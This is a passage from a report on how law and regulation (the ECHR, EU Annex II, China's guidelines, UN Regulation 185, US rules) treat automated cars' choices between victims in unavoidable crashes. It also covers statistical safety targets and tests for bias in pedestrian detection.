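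Kirchmair thinks manufacturers have no right to decide whether cars should spare the larger group, and so objects to leaving the question open. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, so a state has to justify whatever it does, including leaving the decision to manufacturers. If it requires cars to spare the larger group, it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller one, and if it forbids this, it lets more people die than necessary.

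Kirchmair reads the Convention as neither requiring nor forbidding a rule that favours the larger group, but leans towards such a rule. One reason is that a car compares probabilities of harm, whereas an order to shoot down a plane kills known people for certain. Another is that road users face broadly similar dangers and might accept the rule before knowing which group they would be in. The first reason is weaker when the probability of harm is high. A pedestrian with a 0.8 chance of dying because the car turned left would probably care little that the planner had only compared risks. Kirchmair would still consider protecting the larger group even if death in the smaller group were almost certain. Scholars in Austria disagree about whether their law allows this, and the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on it.

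### The European clauses

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for the type approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It applies to vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. Annex II lists what the driving system must be able to do, and three of its points concern the choice between people in an emergency:

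- Point 2.1.1.1 prohibits "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when an alternative risk to human life is unavoidable.
- Point 2.1.1.2 states that the protection of human life outside the vehicle must not be subordinated to the protection of life inside.
- Point 2.1.2 states that the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of road users' vulnerability.

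The two bans use the word "shall", which makes them binding. The "should" in the point about vulnerability is weaker.

| Question | German panel (2017) | German act and decree (2021–22) | EU Annex II (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the car weigh age, sex or disability? | No | No, when harm to life is unavoidable | No, when a risk to life is unavoidable |
| May it count victims? | No offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Not settled | Not settled |
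| Do uninvolved people have special protection? | Yes | Only against being ranked below passengers | Not mentioned |
| May passengers come first? | Not at the expense of uninvolved people | No | No |

The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment changes some definitions and adds an annex on automated valet parking, but it doesn't change Annex II, so all three points remain in the consolidated version of 24 March 2026. They also apply to cars that park themselves.

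A system can treat people unequally without any weighting. Under the new annex, for example, the manufacturer of a parking system specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The size the manufacturer chooses affects small children most.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an interpretation of the regulation in 2024, but its main text gives no guidance on this part of Annex II. Manufacturers and approval authorities therefore have to work out for themselves how the clauses apply to hard cases.

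### Does counting heads weigh people?

The number of people in a group is not a characteristic of anyone in it, so the wording of point 2.1.1.1 allows a car to take that number into account. The rule's history supports this reading. The German panel used separate sentences to ban distinctions by personal features and the offsetting of victims against one another, which suggests that it saw them as different things. The later texts took over only the ban on distinctions.

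It is less clear whether the car has to count. Point 2.1.1 requires it to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users". If this means minimising the sum of everyone's risk, a car in the RISK version should hit the truck. If it means lowering each person's risk as far as possible, the requirement doesn't determine which path the car should take, because every path that is safer for one person is more dangerous for another. Kirchmair thinks the wording allows either reading.

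### Children, older people and wheelchair users

The ban on weighting doesn't stop a car from slowing down near a school because it has detected children, even though the car is reacting to their age. The ban applies only when the car has to choose between risks to different people, and slowing down early rarely endangers anyone else. Other parts of Annex II require the system to anticipate danger from pedestrians and cyclists, including those it can't yet see, and list wheelchair users among the road users it must detect and respond to. A car may therefore recognise a wheelchair and give the person more time to cross, but it may not use the disability to decide whom to hit.

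The ban is harder to reconcile with the instruction to consider vulnerability. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and a collision would kill the younger one with probability 0.4 and the older one with probability 0.6. Frailty is a kind of vulnerability, but it is also part of a person's physical constitution. The most natural way to satisfy both rules is to consider vulnerability by type of road user, so that a pedestrian counts as more vulnerable than someone in a car, and to ignore differences between individual pedestrians. The car would then treat both pedestrians as equally at risk. If it chose between them at random, about 500 people would die in a thousand such emergencies, compared with 400 if it always hit the younger person. On this reading, Leben's algorithm could not use age to estimate a person's chance of survival.

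A helmet is a borderline case. It makes a motorcyclist less vulnerable, but it is equipment the rider chose to wear, so it probably isn't a personal characteristic. Annex II therefore seems to allow a car to steer towards a rider with a helmet rather than one without.

The ban also allows developers to use personal characteristics while they build the system. Hölzer explains that training data may need labels for specific groups of people so that the software learns to detect them reliably, and that developers may have to give rare cases extra weight. This weights training examples by personal characteristics, but it happens long before an emergency and makes the car treat people more equally.

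### May the car draw lots?

A random draw does not depend on anyone's age or sex or give passengers priority, so neither ban excludes it. The duty to minimise risk is harder to satisfy. If the duty means minimising total risk, Scharding's weighted lottery violates it, because the lottery leads to more expected deaths than the fewest-deaths rule in both versions of the scenario.

Kirchmair also thinks random programming would be hard to defend under Article 2 of the Convention, because over many accidents more people would die than if cars protected the larger group. This objection does not apply to a random choice between options with equal risks, such as left and right in the CERTAIN version.

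### Is passenger-first excluded?

A car that always puts its passengers first breaks point 2.1.1.2, because in the RISK version it turns towards the single pedestrian to spare its passenger a smaller risk.

It is less obvious whether the clause forbids a mild preference for occupants, because it contains no number. In Contissa and colleagues' adjustable formula, any *x* above 0.5 values a life inside the car more than a life outside it, so on the natural reading 0.5 is the limit. The clause would, however, let a car give its occupants less weight than other people, although the car would still have to minimise risks to them.

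A car that always brakes in its lane also spares its passenger rather than the four pedestrians in the RISK version. It probably complies, because its rule doesn't refer to who is inside. A manufacturer could therefore choose such a rule to protect its customers and describe it as neutral.

The clause has a larger gap, because point 2 of Annex II covers only emergencies. In ordinary traffic, where the Munich researchers feared that cars would drive closer to cyclists, Annex II requires only "appropriate distances", without giving a value. The regulation's general safety standard doesn't close the gap either, because it compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with the risk from manually driven vehicles. In an invented example, human drivers injure 60 occupants and 40 people outside, while automated vehicles injure 20 occupants and 60 people outside over the same distance.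 The total falls from 100 to 80, but people outside the vehicles are worse off. Hölzer warns that fewer accidents overall may hide such a shift.

### China's guidelines

China's Ministry of Science and Technology released its ethics guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025, through a subcommittee on AI ethics. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, the guidelines cover every level of automation, from emergency assistance for a human driver to full self-driving, and their basic principles include safety, fairness and transparency.

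*New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that the Chinese guidelines prioritise human life inside and outside the vehicle and expect the system to look for ways to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, explains in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) that this means reducing harm to humans as far as possible. Gong also names algorithmic discrimination among the risks the guidelines aim to prevent. This wording is vaguer than the European ban on weighting. For example, a developer could argue that using age to predict injuries helps to minimise harm, while a critic could call it discrimination.

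The guidelines also assign responsibility by level of automation. The human driver is responsible when the system only assists. At the middle levels, the driver, the developer or the manufacturer is responsible, depending on the situation. Wang reports that with full automation, the driving system itself generally bears the main responsibility. A driving system can't pay compensation or stand trial, so in practice a company or an owner would have to take responsibility.

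The guidelines appear to be advisory. Neither Li nor Wang mentions a penalty for ignoring them. The same subcommittee also drew up ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research, which the ministry's notice (2024) offered to institutions and researchers for reference. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the driving guidelines don't bind manufacturers as Annex II does.

Li describes a duty for developers to clearly document the algorithms and models behind a driving system and make them accessible, to protect the public's right to know. This goes further than anything in the European clauses on weighing people. If developers have to publish the weights in a cost function, anyone could check whether passengers count for more than pedestrians, but outsiders would learn much less from a general description.

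### Should public opinion help to set the rule?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, the author of the 2023 article, argue in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that the public should have a say in such rules. They don't want to turn survey results directly into law. As Hölzer describes it, their method works roughly like this:

1. Collect people's moral preferences in well-designed studies, and set aside those that reflect a bias or a badly posed question.
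2. Compare the remaining preferences with established moral theories.
3. Support a policy more strongly the better it fits both.
4. If the result is unclear, use human rights as a tie-breaker.

Paulo and Kirchmair extended a method by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane by adding the tie-breaker, and they apply it to age. Moral Machine participants strongly preferred sparing the young, but 61.1 per cent of those in Bigman and Gray's study wanted the car to treat all ages equally. Moral theories also conflict, since Kantian ethics forbids such distinctions while a utilitarian might favour people with more years ahead of them. The human right to equality then breaks the tie against using age, which is also the position of the German act and Annex II.

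Paulo and Kirchmair think the most important finding is that most people want to protect the larger group. They cite Bigman and Gray for the claim that when people could choose equal treatment, only 17.9 per cent did, and 81.6 per cent still wanted to protect the larger group. Hölzer believes they swapped the two figures, because the study's supplementary data seem to show 81.6 per cent for equal treatment. If so, the book loses an important piece of evidence, but Bigman and Gray's first study and the Moral Machine's sliders also showed support for saving larger groups.

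Hölzer welcomes public involvement but finds the method incomplete because it doesn't specify how much weight public preferences should have relative to moral theory. Human rights can rule out some policies, but several may remain that fit both public opinion and moral theory. Whether numbers should count is one example, since Kirchmair himself reads the right to life as compatible with either answer.

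### Rules that a car can follow

Paulo and Kirchmair write that "regulation needs to talk to code", meaning that machines need more precise instructions than people do. Hölzer agrees but thinks they neglect what cars can do. In their cases, they assume an advanced car that operates anywhere and knows the traffic along its whole route, whereas an approved system works only within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Hölzer also wants lawmakers to rely only on surveys whose scenarios a real car could face, and to decide how much unequal treatment they will accept when it results from sensor limits.

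Hölzer's main recommendation is to make braking the default, partly for legal reasons. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a swerve to be at least as safe as braking. The German act doesn't state this condition, but Hölzer reads it into the act's duty to avoid and reduce harm, because a swerve can't be relied on to reduce harm unless the car can predict the result. Hölzer also argues that braking fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules, under which the car should put risk reduction first, obey traffic law and interfere as little as possible. Most real dilemmas would probably begin with someone breaking the law, and Hölzer finds it questionable to shift the danger onto people who obeyed it.

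The RISK version shows how much this argument depends on unknown dangers. Braking leads to 1.0 expected deaths, and hitting the truck leads to at most 1.0, even if the passenger is certain to die. Uncertainty about the passenger's survival therefore can't make braking the better choice on that measure. Braking is better only if the swerve might hurt people whom the car hasn't detected, or if the car has overestimated the danger to the four pedestrians. Both are realistic, but a manufacturer would need evidence of how often they occur.

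Making braking the default also does not ban swerving. Annex II requires the system to carry out appropriate emergency manoeuvres, including evasive steering as well as braking. A car that could never steer around an obstacle might therefore fail to comply, even if it braked perfectly.

### Finding a forbidden weight

As part of approving a car for sale, an authority can check the manufacturer's documents and software for forbidden weights. If the software uses an explicit cost function, the authority can check whether the formula includes age or sex and whether it gives passengers a higher weight than other people. The simulation test for Contissa and colleagues' ethical knob would also reveal a preference for passengers.

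A trained network is harder to check because it may have no input called "age" and still react to a person's height or way of walking. The authority would have to test whether the car behaves differently when only the person in front of it changes.

The data that Annex II requires a car to record would be of little help in working out after a crash why the car chose its manoeuvre. The car must log events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a system failure, together with the position, time and software version. The timestamp may be off by a second, which can be longer than the whole emergency. Annex II does not require the car to store the trajectories it rejected or the risks it calculated for each person. If a car hit the truck in the RISK version, its log could show an investigator that an emergency manoeuvre came before the collision, but not whether the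 car had counted the pedestrians, drawn lots or considered someone's age.

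## Approval by audit: UN Regulation No. 185 and the safety case

The European ban on weighing people has little effect unless someone checks a car for forbidden weights before it goes on sale. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments agree on technical vehicle rules, approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Under these rules, an authority mainly audits how the manufacturer manages safety and reviews the manufacturer's own argument that its driving system is safe enough. The authority could do both thoroughly without finding out whom the car would endanger in an unavoidable collision.

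### One set of rules under two agreements

The Forum voted twice on identical rules, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It adopted them as UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement.

The 1958 agreement works through type approval and mutual recognition. Once an authority in one member country approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the agreement, but they were among 13 countries that voted for the global technical regulation, which has no mutual recognition. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country then decides through its own legal process whether to adopt any of the text, and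 that the United States almost certainly won't. According to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China's delegate said the country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

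Mutual recognition gives the authority that grants an approval a lot of influence. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also covered those that only accept another country's approval. Britain's delegate answered that they covered only the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If that authority never asks how a car distributes harm, other countries may accept the car without anyone having asked.

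### What the authority examines

The European regulation (text on EUR-Lex) assigns the assessment to approval authorities or their technical services, which are testing organisations that work for the authorities. UN vehicle regulations generally use the same arrangement.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, with documented processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or what happens after a test driver reports a near miss. They could also ask who decided how much weight the car gives to the passenger's risk, and who approved it, but a company can document that decision well even if few people would accept the weight it chose.

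**The safety case.** This is the manufacturer's structured argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. An invented fragment for emergencies could look like this:

- Claim: when a collision is unavoidable, the car makes it less severe.
- Argument: the car brakes as early and as hard as it can, and a slower impact causes milder injuries.
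- Evidence: in 10,000 simulated emergencies, the car hit obstacles at 5 metres per second on average, compared with 9 for an attentive human driver.

A reviewer can check each of these lines and find nothing wrong, but the fragment would fit a car that always brakes in its lane equally well as one that follows maximin. In the RISK version of the scenario with the four pedestrians, both cars drive straight at them.

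Manufacturers can't stage enough dangerous situations on real roads, so much of the evidence comes from simulation, and the authority has to judge whether the simulator is credible. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) separates verification, which checks that the software calculates its model correctly, from validation, which compares the results with reality. A company can validate a simulated braking distance on a test track, but an estimate such as a pedestrian's 0.8 chance of dying has to come from crash records or injury models, because no track test can confirm it.

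**Track and road tests** show how the real car behaves, and the authority may ask for extra tests or demonstrations. But Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the Forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). An authority could stage the RISK version on a track with dummies and watch which way the car steers, but none of the published summaries of the rules lists such a test.

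Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and protect it against tampering. The draft also required the data to be in standard formats and the manufacturer to explain how to read it. Like the log that Annex II requires, this record would reveal little about a choice between victims unless it included the trajectories the vehicle rejected.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. One proposal would stop listing collisions as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some are unavoidable, such as when a road user suddenly appears in front of the car (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*). That reasoning is fair, but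 a car may have chosen between victims in these crashes, so regulators would still need reports of them under another heading.

### What happens when a system fails

In countries with type approval, a manufacturer that fails the assessment can't sell the vehicle until it fixes the problem. UN vehicle regulations normally let the authority withdraw an approval if production vehicles no longer match the approved type.

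Crashes during testing are less clear-cut failures. In spring 2026, the engineering standards body SAE proposed requiring manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the driving system in their road tests. If the system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This analysis would be useful for explaining why a crash happened, but investigators would need a separate one to find out why the car hit one person and not another.

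The rules also have gaps. According to a British paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer must still meet a requirement that has no assessment provisions, but two authorities could check it quite differently, or one might barely check it at all.

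### "Aim to mitigate its severity"

Sidley quotes the January 2026 draft as requiring the driving system, when it can't avoid a collision, to "aim to mitigate its severity". The clause probably reached the final text intact, because the last changes before the vote, as GlobalAutoRegs describes them, mostly concerned numbering, fallback manoeuvres and data recording.

The clause leaves a designer a lot of freedom. In the RISK version, hitting the truck is the least severe option if severity means expected deaths, which are 0.3 on that path and 1.0 straight ahead. Going straight is the least severe if severity means impact speed or the highest risk to any one person, which is 0.25 straight ahead and 0.3 on the truck path. Only the path to the left is not the least severe on any of the three measures, so the clause may at least count against a car that puts its passenger first.

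The word "its" can be read even more narrowly, to mean that the system only has to soften the particular collision it is about to have. The collision with the four pedestrians is avoidable if the car hits someone else, so on this reading the clause would apply only after the system had selected whom to hit.

Sidley's account of the draft doesn't mention a ban on weighing personal characteristics or on putting passengers first. Neither does Gardner (2026), *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, or UN News' report on the vote, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Summaries can omit a short clause, so the regulation may still contain such a ban. If it doesn't, a car that weighed age could satisfy the UN rules and still break the European ones. The EU would then have to make sure that accepting a foreign approval didn't also mean accepting such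 weighting.

### Animals, children and insects

The rules protect the vehicle's occupants and "other road users", so the definition of a road user determines whose risk the safety case has to cover. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to that definition. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the other experts pointed to an annex of the draft, which already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the proposal until a July meeting in Brussels, so the Forum voted in June on a definition that did not include animals.

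The idea came back as a proposal for the guidance document that will explain how to apply the rules. Under the proposal, "other road user" would include sentient beings that can't be expected to react predictably to traffic rules or a vehicle's signals, "such as children and animals" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). A companion proposal would add children and animals to the examples of safety-relevant objects, and another would add animals to the example driving situations. The Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

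The proposal groups children with animals because both are hard to predict, and it doesn't imply that their lives count equally. For children, the effect would be small but useful, since a safety case would have to show that the car's design accounts for them running into the road. If a dog counts as a road user, a manufacturer has to decide how much risk to a passenger is reasonable to save it. The German panel's Rule 7 puts people before animals, and a similar sentence in the UN guidance would settle most cases. The objection about insects also seems easy to meet, because the guidance could set a minimum size or name the kinds of animal that count.

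### One death in ten million hours

Regulation No. 185 sets no numerical safety target. A footnote in the European regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

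To see how hard the number is to prove, suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per hour and deaths occur independently. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*r* × *T*)

If *r* is exactly 10⁻⁷, this chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* × *T* is about 3, so *T* is about 30 million hours. A fleet that drives this long without a death has therefore shown with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below the target. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there is one death, the fleet needs about 47 million hours in total for the same confidence, and if there are two, it needs about 63 million.

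China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times. If each drove for ten hours a day, they would reach 30 million hours in just over a year. But the cars belong to several companies with different software. One company with 1,000 cars would need about eight years, and would update its software many times in that period.

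Good systems can also fail this test through bad luck. A system with half the permitted death rate has only about a 22 per cent chance of driving 30 million hours without a death. Nobody could demand this proof before a vehicle goes on sale, so the safety case has to use evidence from simulation, less serious crashes and near misses.

The European Commission has studied how well different warning signs separate crashes from normal driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it tested them on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary human driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left until a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Both scores are good, but the distance to the vehicle ahead doesn't measure how much room a car gives a cyclist beside it.

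### Choices inside the target

Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead of per hour, or to count fatal accidents instead of deaths. The choice of measure can change which car passes.

A permitted rate of one death in ten million hours works out to one death per 200 million kilometres for a shuttle that averages 20 km/h, and one per billion kilometres for a car that averages 100 km/h. The same hourly rate therefore allows the shuttle five times as many deaths per kilometre as the car.

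Counting fatal accidents instead of deaths can change whom a car should hit. If the four pedestrians in the RISK version would either all live or all die, going straight causes fewer fatal accidents than hitting the truck but more deaths, as the comparison with maximin showed. A manufacturer that counted fatal accidents would therefore have the car drive at the pedestrians.

The manufacturer also chooses the transport service for the comparison. A driverless minibus could be compared with buses or with taxis, and choosing the safer service makes the standard stricter. If no data exist on a comparable service, the manufacturer doesn't have to use data on a less similar one. Ciuffo and colleagues leave it to the manufacturer to justify the link between the data and the criterion, so an authority that reads the justification closely can uncover some of these choices.

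### The same total with different victims

Emergencies like the RISK version are rare, so a fleet total does not reveal the choice between victims. The table shows the deaths each rule would add, as a share of the 10⁻⁷ target, if one such emergency occurred in every 100 million hours of driving.

| Rule | Expected deaths per emergency | Share of the target | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 0.3 | 3% | The passenger |
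| Scharding's lottery | 0.625 | 6% | Whoever loses the draw |
| Passenger first | 0.8 | 8% | The single pedestrian |
| Maximin | 1.0 | 10% | The four pedestrians |

All four rules leave at least 90 per cent of the target for the rest of the car's driving, so a manufacturer could adopt any of them and still meet the target. A regulator also couldn't identify the rule from total deaths. If the rest of the driving caused five deaths per 100 million hours, an observer would need roughly seven billion hours of data for an 80 per cent chance of telling maximin from the fewest-deaths rule.

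The larger effect probably comes from ordinary driving. As under the European comparison of overall risk, a fleet could meet the target while shifting danger from its occupants to people outside the vehicles.

An obvious remedy is to set a separate limit for each group, such as occupants, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but these limits would take more driving to verify. If each group's limit were a quarter of the target, a fleet would need 120 million hours without a death in that group to prove that it stayed below the limit. Limits on serious injuries would need less driving because such injuries are more common than deaths. Even without new limits, an authority could require manufacturers to break down their reports by type of road user. This would take little effort and would reveal a large shift of risk between groups fairly early.

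### The careful and competent driver

According to Gardner, the central principle of the UN rules is that a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or much too fast.

British law uses nearly the same words. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. Both aims concern how much harm occurs, so they allow the same shift of risk onto people outside the vehicle unless the statement addresses it.

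Gardner expects Britain to align its technical requirements with the UN rules but keep its own system of authorisation, operator licensing and supervision. As of July 2026, the secondary legislation for that system was still to come.

The standard can help settle some ethical questions in ordinary traffic. A careful driver slows down beside a row of parked vans and gives cyclists plenty of room, so a car that squeezed past cyclists to protect its passenger would not meet the standard. It is much less helpful in the last second before a crash, because a human driver with half a second to react doesn't weigh four pedestrians against a passenger, and two careful drivers might well steer in different directions.

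The standard also needs a definition before anyone can test against it. One proposal for the UN guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver, taking account of national differences (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The authority could then question that explanation, but the company would be the first to define the standard it has to meet.

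### Self-certification and permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Sidley notes that the United States has no federal regulation for driving systems comparable to the European one. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would extend NHTSA's powers over vehicles with these systems and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

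NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems and behaviour after a crash. None of the chapter titles refers to how a car should distribute risk among people. NHTSA has also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would require participants to submit independent assessments of their safety processes, according to NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. The assessments would resemble the UN audit, but a company could avoid them by not applying to the programme.

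California has its own permit system. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The state can stop a service without waiting for a federal standard, but people can learn no more about a car's priorities from a permit than from the evidence behind it.

### What a safety case would have to claim

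Waymo published an account of its safety-case method in 2023. It covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service, and explains how the company judges whether its evidence is good enough to deploy. It does not contain the full safety case for a particular car. An outside auditor could confirm that Waymo follows the method without learning how its planner weighs risk to a passenger against risk to a pedestrian.

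Auditors examine the claims in a safety case. The published descriptions of the UN rules don't include a requirement for a claim about how harm is distributed. A manufacturer could add one, for example that its planner gives a given risk the same weight for people inside and outside the car. The evidence could be the planner's cost function and the simulation test that would reveal the setting of an ethical knob.

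A trained network that does all the driving has no such formula, so the evidence would have to come almost entirely from tests of its behaviour. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN experts examine whether these systems need their own requirements, partly because their behaviour may be hard to reproduce.

It could also become unclear who is responsible for the claim. A British paper considers letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier from repeating the assessment for every vehicle model, but the paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear. For instance, the supplier might decide how much weight the system gives a pedestrian's risk, while the carmaker decides how well the bonnet cushions an impact.

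Retraining a car's AI for a software update can change how closely the car passes cyclists, even if nobody intended it. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, including training data, testing and changes to models, partly so that authorities don't have to approve every updated model again. Under this proposal, the company would have to catch unintended changes itself, so an auditor should ask which tests it repeats after each update and whether any of them measures the risk to each group of road users.

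## Testing whether a car treats people unequally: pedestrian detection and swapped-person tests

A car can brake later for some people than for others even if its cost function gives everyone the same weight, because the planner can protect only the people the perception software has detected. An inspector who read only the cost function would miss this problem.

### Whom the detectors miss

The best-known measurements come from *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023). They ran eight neural-network pedestrian detectors that researchers use widely on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. Two people labelled the visible pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult. One of the datasets already had labels for skin tone.

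The eight detectors missed an average of 46.6 per cent of the children and 26.9 per cent of the adults, and every detector did worse on children. This is probably because children are smaller and fill fewer pixels, as the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, but the gap remained when the researchers randomly discarded up to 80 per cent of the adults.

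The finding on skin tone was much less stable. In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed 38.6 per cent of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1 per cent of light-skinned ones. Nearly all of that difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each had a gap of about 30 percentage points. The other six averaged about 0.2 points. In the revised version, which Li and colleagues retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average skin-tone gap for all eight is 0.44 points and not statistically significant, while the age gap is still about 20 points. It also reports that six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men at night. News reports that repeat the original title are therefore out of date on skin tone, although the finding on children still stands.

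### Newer and larger studies

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They looked at posture instead of age or skin tone, sorting people automatically by the positions of their joints. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight or appeared side-on to the camera. The side-on result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car usually appear that way.

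Hiding a pedestrian's legs raised the miss rate more than hiding the face. For one detector, ALFNet, a hidden ankle raised it by about 30 percentage points and a hidden nose by about 4, and ankles are what a parked car hides first. Cascade R-CNN, the detector with the lowest overall miss rate, also had the smallest gaps in miss rate, so improving a detector for everyone may also remove much of its unfairness.

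Wheelchair users often have bent or partly hidden legs, but these figures don't measure how often detectors miss them. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people with mobility aids, the widely used driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians with such aids from those without.

These studies used camera images, but many self-driving cars also have lidar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares the two sensors on 187,544 objects from the nuScenes driving dataset. The camera found and the lidar missed 13.7 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 5.3 per cent of cars and 2.9 per cent of trucks. For all objects together, this happened most often at 10 to 30 metres, where a car in a town has to decide whether to brake. The analysis doesn't separate children from adults, but small objects depended most on the camera, so lidar probably doesn't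 remove the disadvantage of being small.

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models to interpret a scene. *AutoTrust* (2024) tested such models with questions about people in traffic images. Two general-purpose models were about 5 to 10 per cent more accurate for younger people than for older ones. Among the models built for driving, one did worse on Asian people and another on white people. Because these gaps vary between models, an auditor can't assume that a gap found in one exists in another.

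### From a missed image to a harder impact

A miss rate isn't yet a risk, because a car's camera takes many images per second and a person missed in one may turn up in the next. In an invented example, a camera takes ten images per second and each miss is independent of the last. With the average miss rates from the first version of the 2023 study, the chance of missing someone in three images in a row is

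- adult: 0.269³ ≈ 2 per cent
- child: 0.466³ ≈ 10 per cent

The car would therefore detect one child in ten at least 0.3 seconds late, but only one adult in fifty. In reality, successive images look alike, so a person missed in one is likely to be missed in the next, but radar or lidar may detect the person before the camera does.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 12 metres to stop. A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 13.9 × 0.3 ≈ 4.2 metres before braking begins. If the car would otherwise have stopped just in front of the pedestrian, it now hits them at

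v = √(2 × 8 × 4.2) ≈ 8.2 metres per second

or about 29 km/h. If timely braking would have led to an impact at 20 km/h, the delay raises the speed to about 36 km/h, which means roughly three times the kinetic energy. No weight in the cost function has changed in either case.

### Swapping only the person

Photographs can't show whether age itself causes a gap, because children and adults also appear in different places, clothes and light. A swapped-person test removes these differences:

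1. Build a simulated scene in which a person steps into the road, and fix every random element.
2. Run the driving system and record when it brakes, how fast it is going and how close it comes to each person.
3. Replace the person with one of another age or skin tone, or with a wheelchair user, and keep the position and walking speed the same.
4. Run the scene again and compare the two trajectories.
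5. Repeat this in many scenes.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child. The car behaves the same in 960 pairs, brakes later for the child in 30 and brakes later for the adult in 10. If the car had no bias, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand such audits. Pairing the scenes makes the test sensitive because only the 40 pairs with different results count in this calculation.

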